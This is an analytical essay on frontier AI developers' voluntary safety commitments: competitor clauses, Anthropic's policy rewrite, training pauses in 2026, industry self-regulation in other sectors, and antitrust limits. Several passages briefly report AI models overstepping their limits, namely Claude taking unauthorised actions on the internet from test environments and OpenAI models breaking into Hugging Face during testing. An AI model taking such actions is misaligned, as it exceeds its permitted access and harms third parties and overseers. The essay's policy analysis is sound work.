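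- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

These conditional pledges leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic is level with two rivals, one of them careless. The policy does not require Anthropic to wait, because it is not clearly ahead and not all of its rivals are careful. Yet the public has most reason to worry about haste in this kind of race. The gap may already matter, because Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models.

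The new version does make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic relies heavily on the risk from other developers to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on safety policy, must approve the decision. If it also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. Since April 2026 the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in circumstances the policy does not list. This is a useful statement of intent, but any company may pause whenever it likes.

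### Competitor clauses at other developers

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, graded models by the risk that remained after safeguards. The company could release models graded "medium" or lower and continue developing those graded "high" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause.

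OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's footnote of the same period because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system. The promise to stay "more protective" also sets a minimum, presumably the rival's own standard. But that minimum depends on the least careful developer, so OpenAI could weaken its safeguards considerably and still exceed it.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause a model's development or release, or take further steps to keep the model below the dangerous level, if the model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company added that its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is looser than OpenAI's because it does not require a rival to have done anything dangerous.

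Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, has the plainest instruction of the four. Meta will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and it cannot reduce the risk enough. The word "uniquely" can work like a competitor clause. If a rival has already released a model that gives an attacker the same help, Meta can argue that its own model does not "uniquely enable" the catastrophe, even though the danger has not fallen.

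| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" | 2026: delay "as needed" if clearly ahead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
| OpenAI | 2023: continue development only if the remaining risk is "high" or lower | 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" after a rival's unsafe release |
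| Google DeepMind | 2024: put work on hold or take further steps if safeguards are not ready | 2025: adoption may depend on whether others do the same |
| Meta | No framework | 2025: stop if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |

The industry copied the competitor clause much as it had copied safety frameworks. A conditional promise can encourage a rival to pause by offering restraint in return for restraint. The clauses of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic's old footnote, mainly let a company do less if others do less, without committing it to do more if others do more. Anthropic's 2026 policy comes closer to an exchange, since it would oblige the company to match its rivals if all of them acted carefully.

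### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) explained its rewrite in a post published with version 3.0. In the policy itself, it argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also argued that no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. It cited a report by the American research institute RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them, but it wrote that policymakers had instead come to prioritize competitiveness and growth. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also referred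 to "heightened competition".

Anthropic's other reason was that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

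Although the ambiguity is a good reason to write better thresholds, it is a weak reason to give up the pause, since Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases anyway. By its own account, the uncertainty mainly hurt its attempts to persuade other companies and governments to act. The argument about rivals therefore has to justify most of the change. It justifies dropping a long pause in a close race, but not a pause shorter than the company's lead.

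Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some went further and decided that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. A promise to stop matters only when the company would rather go on, so on this view, a promise that the company rewrites as that moment approaches never constrained it.

Anthropic's documents support part of this criticism. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen", and said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Anthropic therefore weakened its pledge in anticipation of having to choose between pausing and breaking its word. That choice was probably not far off. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had reported that it was becoming harder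 to rule out that its models had passed a threshold for automating research.

However, the policy did sometimes constrain the company. To meet the level 3 standard, Anthropic developed filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, although it judged that the model had not passed the research threshold. The policy required a similar report only for models past that threshold. The promises about procedure have also lasted. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces several of them through the versions up to 2.2, including the promise to appoint an officer responsible for the policy. Version 3.4 keeps that role.

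Anthropic described the cost of its level 3 safeguards as reasonable. It kept its safety policy for two and a half years while it found the burden acceptable, and changed the policy when it expected the burden to grow. The policy did constrain Anthropic, but less than its 2023 wording suggested.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

In the month it gave up the unconditional pause, Anthropic kept another commitment at considerable cost. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. Anthropic did not give in, although it had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The government designated it a supply-chain risk, a label intended to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems.

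The courts have disagreed about the designation, which the government made under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one version to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

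The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This reasoning could discourage other developers from making similar promises. A company can enforce limits on how customers use its model only if it keeps some control over the model, and the ruling allows the government to exclude a supplier for keeping that control.

Anthropic's argument against pausing while rivals continued could also have justified accepting the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused them, even though rivals had accepted and the military could still use AI for whatever the law allowed. A frontier developer can lose a $200 million customer and continue to train leading models, whereas a long pause could end its influence over the field. The designation put more business at risk than the contract was worth, but it did not stop Anthropic from competing.

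Refusing may also have helped Anthropic commercially. The customer boycott of OpenAI over its own Pentagon agreement suggests that some buyers care about such limits. Nobody has shown that business from these customers offset Anthropic's losses, and the company could not have known in February how the courts or the public would react.

### Moonshot's weaker hacking model

To limit misuse, the Chinese developer Moonshot accepted a measurable loss of hacking ability in its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

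Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so anyone can download the model and try to remove its refusals. Keeping knowledge out of the training data is therefore more useful for an open model than for one that stays on the developer's servers, though a determined user could train the knowledge back in. The restraint was also modest, since Moonshot gave up about a tenth of the score and the model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

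Moonshot doesn't seem to have lost much by its restraint. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The case shows that a developer outside the main voluntary agreements can restrain itself in a competitive market, but not that Moonshot would accept a loss large enough to put it behind its competitors.

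### Training halts in 2026

OpenAI's partial pause on Astra, a model it was developing, is the clearest case of a company slowing down in line with its own framework. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it was pausing some of the work and that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

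On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the decision to the evidence about Astra and, separately, the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and required stronger safeguards.

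OpenAI had two reasons for the delay, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was due to the framework. During the two-week stop, the company tightened the security of its research environments, which it would probably have had to do after the break-in anyway. The framework was also incomplete. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI therefore had to write part of the rule when it already had a model the rule applied to. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began revising the framework that month. Its new monitoring increased the computing power it needed by about 20%, and this increase continues after training resumes.

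Anthropic paused some of its own reinforcement learning within weeks of OpenAI's pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it acted after Claude had taken unauthorised actions on the internet from test environments. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. For a short time, the two leading developers were both holding back part of their training without a treaty or formal agreement. But each was responding to its own incident, so this is poor evidence that one company's restraint caused the other's.

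On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, although the decision did not follow an accident. The stated aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay affects pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and will last until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic had first sold shares to the public eleven days before the announcement, and its new investors might have been expected to want speed.

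This is better evidence of voluntary restraint than a pause after a break-in, because no incident forced the company to act. But Amodei presented it as a choice, not as something the scaling policy required. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about the length of the delay. Developers rarely publish their training schedules in advance, so nobody outside the company could tell if it had planned to start in January for other reasons.

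### Precision, staff, customers and cost

Precise promises are easier to check and give critics something to object to, but companies can still change them and do not necessarily keep them for longer. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the lapse and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. With a vaguer promise, there would have been no lapse to report. Google also had a precise list of excluded uses, which it later deleted.

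Staff pressure helped end Google's work on Project Maven in 2018 but did not prevent its Pentagon contract in 2026. Employees can enforce a promise only if they know what the company is doing and would be hard to replace. Anthropic's policy protects staff who report violations. But in July 2026 the company stopped giving its complete risk reports to all employees with ordinary clearance, and now guarantees them to at least 200 people. The rest receive a version with minimal redactions. The change has a reasonable security motive, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice a broken promise.

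Customers can pressure developers to keep their commitments or to abandon them. The Pentagon's demands encouraged developers to abandon their limits, while consumers boycotted OpenAI because it seemed to have done so. Consumers are more likely to react to a contract that makes the news than to a changed footnote in a safety framework, even if the footnote matters more.

The loss a developer faces by keeping a promise explains more of the record than precision, staff or customers do, especially whether that loss is limited or open-ended. Anthropic's safeguards and lost contract, Moonshot's drop in performance and OpenAI's two-week stop all involved losses that the company could survive. Anthropic had also promised an unconditional pause, which could have lasted until a safety problem was solved, and nobody knew how long that would take. It withdrew that promise before it had to keep it. This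 fits the payoff table, in which a developer can hold back if it loses little by pausing alone.

The evidence comes from a handful of companies, mostly over two years, and the explanations overlap. Anthropic's limits on military use were both precise and affordable, so it is unclear from that case which mattered more. Several of the sacrifices also did not fulfill a promise. Moonshot had not pledged to weaken its model, Anthropic's policy did not clearly require the November delay, and Anthropic had made no such promise in 2022 when it held back its first Claude model. Company leaders sometimes make sacrifices for safety without having promised to, but the public cannot rely on this restraint because it depends on who is in charge.

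## What self-regulation in other industries shows

Other industries have tried to make restraint depend less on who runs each company by agreeing on common rules and holding one another to them. American chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators and stockbrokers each built a self-regulation scheme that has lasted for decades, and molecular biologists once agreed to suspend a line of research. The evidence is best for the chemical industry, because enough companies stayed outside its scheme for researchers to compare them with its members.

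### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). People who did not live near a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could not restore its reputation alone. In 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. By the time of the study, the association had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output.

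The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but did not specify results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose its own target and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so.

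King and Lenox studied whether peer pressure, shared values and the exchange of good methods could replace penalties. They compared plants of similar size that made similar products, using companies' reports to the government of toxic chemical releases, weighted by how harmful each chemical was. The sample covered 1,500 companies, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Members improved more slowly than non-members.

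This difference could have an innocent explanation, because companies that found pollution hard to reduce may have joined to get help. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between plants, membership had no statistically significant effect. But few plants joined or left during the study, so this test could easily have missed an effect.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with the problem by using the fact that a company joins the programme with all its plants at once. If pressure in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. They followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001 and measured pollution relative to the number of employees. Members' plants did no better than comparable plants outside the programme. In several versions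 of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9%, which would cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

The uncorrected figures suggested the opposite. On this measure, members' air pollution fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, and non-members' by only 2.6%. The association could therefore have published a true statistic that made the programme look more effective than it was. Both studies mainly concern the programme before 2002, when it had no outside certification, so they are evidence about self-regulation without checks and offer little evidence of what Responsible Care has achieved since.

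### Why a scheme without sanctions attracts poor performers

Suppose, with invented figures, that membership of a safety scheme is worth $10 million to a dirty company, which needs to reassure its neighbours, and $2 million to a clean company, whose neighbours already trust it. Joining costs $1 million in fees. Meeting the standard would cost the dirty company another $15 million, while the clean company already meets it. If nobody checks, the dirty company gains $9 million by joining and changing nothing, while the clean company gains $1 million. The dirty company therefore has more reason to join. Once the neighbours realise this, membership loses its value, and the clean company, which gained least, will probably leave first.

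If inspections were backed by expulsion, the dirty company would have to spend $16 million for a benefit worth $10 million, so it would stay out and the neighbours could trust the members again. Without enforcement, dirty companies have reason to join, a problem economists call adverse selection. King and Lenox add that a common label makes companies harder to tell apart, and that after an accident a member can cite the scheme as proof that it followed accepted practice. A frontier developer with weak safeguards has the same reasons to sign an unenforced accord.

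The chemical industry's scheme was so lenient partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another. The nuclear industry found ways around this problem.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every American utility that operated a reactor, however well it ran its own plant. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because everyone in the industry believed that another serious accident at any plant could close them all.

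INPO sends a team to each nuclear plant every year or two. The team includes engineers from other utilities, who watch operators and maintenance crews at work and know from experience what a badly run plant looks like. INPO then grades the plant, and the chief executives learn one another's grades at a private yearly meeting. According to Rees, the embarrassment of a poor grade in front of their peers moved executives more than a regulator's fine did.

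Financial incentives reinforced the embarrassment. The utilities' mutual insurer requires members to belong to INPO and considers its grades when setting premiums. Federal law also requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident at another plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers, so each utility has a direct financial interest in how the others run their reactors.

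Peer pressure still sometimes failed. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty, and the company's two most senior executives left the following year. Rees concluded that INPO depended on a regulator in the background that could do what INPO could not. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

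American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the end of the 1980s. How much INPO contributed is hard to know, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every operator joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note for concentrated industries in general. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages operators to speak frankly but leaves the public to take its judgement on trust. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in the years it took to develop.

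Unlike AI developers, most of the utilities were regional monopolies, so they could spend money and time on safety without losing customers to one another, and they could usually recover the cost through regulated prices.

### FINRA and the brokers

Stockbrokers do compete for customers, so their self-regulation is a better test of whether a scheme can survive commercial rivalry. Their self-regulatory body, FINRA, took its present form in 2007, but its predecessor goes back to a 1938 law that let brokers' associations regulate their members under SEC supervision. Almost any firm that trades securities for the public must belong. FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses brokers and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

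A firm that resigns from FINRA loses the right to do business with the public, so FINRA can impose penalties that a voluntary association could not. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million to customers, for failures that included misleading information and system outages. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

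Critics doubt that an industry-funded body is strict enough. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor. Examiners visited his brokerage repeatedly without uncovering the fraud, which he ran through an advisory business largely outside their jurisdiction. The SEC also missed it, despite detailed warnings, so the case does not clearly support replacing self-regulation with a public agency.

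FINRA's treatment of repeat offenders is a more telling weakness. In a 2019 study of its disciplinary records, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA made the records public but did not stop firms from hiring the offenders.

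Some firms complain instead that a private body has too much power over them. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI standards body that could exclude companies from the market would probably also need a public agency to review such decisions.

### The 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that someone might put genes from a cancer-causing virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the moratorium.

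About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where AI researchers would draw up their own principles in 2017. They replaced the moratorium with a graded system, in which riskier experiments required stronger containment and the most dangerous ones remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this system into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants.

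The scientists' own promise had to last only seven months. It delayed research but threatened nobody's income, because there was hardly any biotechnology industry yet, and it covered a small community whose members read one another's papers. Afterwards, researchers who broke the rules risked losing public funding. Martin Cline of the University of California lost federal grants and a senior post after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval.

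This arrangement did not cover private companies, because they did not need the grants. Many followed the guidelines anyway, and in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for every laboratory in the city. Bills to do the same nationally failed in Congress. Frontier AI developers are more like these companies than like Berg's colleagues, because investors and customers pay for their research and no public funder can withdraw their funding.

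### The conditions, applied to frontier AI

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | FINRA | DNA research from 1976 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Poor grades, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | Fines, suspension, exclusion | Loss of grants | None from an industry body |
| Monitoring | Self-assessment | Peer inspection | Inspections and market data | Local committees and the NIH | Evaluators the companies invite |
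| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Credible threat of law | Moderate | Constant | Constant | Strong at first | Growing but uncertain |

Industries often start self-regulation schemes because their companies share a reputation. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe. The chemical industry fit this description, but its Responsible Care program failed to reduce pollution. A shared reputation gives each company a reason to want its rivals to behave well, but each still saves money by neglecting its own commitments.

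An accident at one AI company also affects the others less than an accident at one nuclear operator did. OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face led to calls for the whole industry to slow down, but customers who lose confidence in one developer can switch to another within minutes, so a rival's accident can even be good for business. Frontier developers also have no mutual insurer. A law could give them a larger stake in one another's safety by making all of them contribute to the damages when one causes a catastrophe, as reactor operators must.

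Monitoring has advanced furthest. METR's access to Anthropic in 2026 was in some ways as deep as an INPO inspection, but Anthropic had chosen to let METR in and could redact what METR published. In September 2026 Musk suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese developers test one another's models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). This is the closest anyone has come to proposing peer inspection on INPO's model. Competitors would know what to look for, but they would benefit from finding faults and could learn valuable secrets during the tests. Utilities didn't have these problems because they served different regions.

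The threat of law can change what companies do even if legislators never act. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found that companies reduced toxic releases when membership of conservation groups rose, which they took as a sign that regulation was more likely. Rising membership could also mean that customers and neighbours cared more, so the result does not isolate the effect of the threat. For AI, the threat became more specific in 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a US House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to admit outside evaluators, and that California's proposals that November included independent monitors and emergency shutdowns.

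Sanctions are the weakest point. The 2026 White House accord has none, and the Frontier Model Forum cannot stop anyone from selling a model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that companies should have to fix the faults that outside testers find, and that people outside the company should learn of failed tests.

### Hassabis's plan and the companies' own version

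In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would have federal oversight, industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model above them would count as "Frontier-class", whether it was open or closed and wherever it came from. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

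At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests about every quarter and eventually write its own secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Once the tests proved reliable, passing them would become compulsory. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

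Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year and said the other leading laboratories agreed with the general direction, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Amodei preferred a government agency, closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' comparison of the two plans. Within three days of Hassabis's essay, the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Bessent had helped develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

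That federal version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already been holding their own talks before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). At the end of the month, their plan was to launch a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies had not said how it would enforce the standards.

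Hassabis's full plan would meet the conditions for monitoring and, in its compulsory stage, for sanctions. Federal oversight would also maintain the threat of law. The companies' version could improve monitoring, especially if auditors had to follow common independence rules. But without the power to exclude anyone, it would be closer to Responsible Care than to FINRA.

Another difference is that FINRA can ignore brokers' objections because the law requires them to join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea of an AI standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A voluntary body would have to persuade Meta to join, perhaps by weakening its rules, or go without one of the largest AI developers.

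### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits and harms to competition. But they condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them, usually including agreements to limit output. A joint promise to stop training or releasing models looks very much like an agreement to limit output, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

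Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would have to make a similar argument.

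Felstead shows how legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment, using a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal pact among the companies, but one company's failed test can still halt another's work. A formal pact is the most legally risky option but also the most useful, for the reason shown in the payoff example. The notifications, checks and penalties needed to make it work would also give a plaintiff the necessary evidence.

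Common testing standards are much safer under antitrust law. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, one expert suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns under current law. Most opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

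Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department restarted these letters in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). They often take months, which Just Security considers too slow for urgent work on AI. However, ProMarket notes that the department expedited several for medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic. A letter also cannot stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

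Officials have shown little support for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He saw this as a request for barriers that would protect leading companies from challengers. The administration later called the companies' bid "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The suspicion is reasonable, but it is a better reason to put a standards body under public supervision than to have no such body.

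Supervision would also reduce the antitrust risk. Courts have shielded some of the securities industry's self-regulation from antitrust claims because the SEC oversees it. When the AI companies went ahead without federal oversight, they gave up the part of FINRA's model that would have best protected a coordinated slowdown from such claims. Felstead notes that a law requiring developers to stop at a stated level of danger would largely remove the risk, because developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

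### Where the comparison with FINRA breaks down

FINRA regulates more than 3,000 firms and can expel any of them without much effect on the market or its own budget. A frontier AI body would have perhaps half a dozen important members, each paying a large share of its costs. Expelling one would cut the body's funding and defeat much of its purpose. INPO also had powerful members, but it could refer an uncooperative one to the NRC.

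The harms also differ. Brokers who cheat customers do so in familiar ways, and FINRA can often order them to repay the money. An AI standards body would have to recognise dangers that nobody has seen before, and no fine could reverse a catastrophe. Its tests would also become outdated quickly, even with quarterly updates.

National licensing gives FINRA and the NRC much of their power. A broker without a licence cannot lawfully serve American customers, and a reactor cannot be copied and shared online. Hassabis would apply his tests to foreign and open models too, but if a Chinese developer published its weights without submitting the model for testing, an American body could do little beyond keeping American companies from offering it. Anyone with enough computing power could still run a copy.

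Release is also a poor time to check for some of the worst risks. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, so a 30-day review before release would have come too late. For dangers that arise inside a laboratory, INPO is a better example than FINRA because its inspectors watch how people run a plant from day to day.

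## Whether voluntary commitments lead to law or delay it

Nuclear operators and stockbrokers followed their industries' rules partly because a public authority backed those rules. Frontier developers' commitments may help create such an authority, or help the companies operate without one. Defenders of voluntary commitments often see them as a way to develop law, in which companies try out a practice, legislators see whether it works, and a statute then makes it compulsory for everyone. Critics suspect that companies make commitments to prevent legislation. In the economic model behind Maxwell and colleagues' study of toxic releases, an industry volunteers just enough restraint that its opponents no longer think a campaign for legislation is worth the expense.

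| | If commitments are drafts of law | If commitments keep law away |
|---|---|---|
| When companies make them | When they have a practice worth sharing | When legislators threaten to act |
| How signers treat bills with the same duties | They support them | They oppose or weaken them |
| What statutes contain | The promises at first, stricter duties later | What companies already do, or nothing |
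| How officials use them | As a starting point | As a reason to wait |

Comparing who supported a specific duty, such as outside auditing, as a voluntary commitment with who supported it as a legal requirement is more informative than looking at timing or at opposition to bills. The White House obtained its 2023 commitments while it was working on regulation, which is to be expected whether commitments lead to law or delay it. Most bills contain more than the companies had promised, so a company that opposes a bill may still accept its own promises becoming law.

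### What legislators took from the companies

The federal government was the first to make part of a voluntary commitment a legal duty. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump ended that duty when he rescinded the order in January 2025.

State legislatures have gone further. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, does much the same. By then the leading developers had been publishing such frameworks for about two years. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a model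 law that Anthropic proposed. Under all nine, developers are expected to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
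| Outside evaluation | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | The same | Required, with exceptions |
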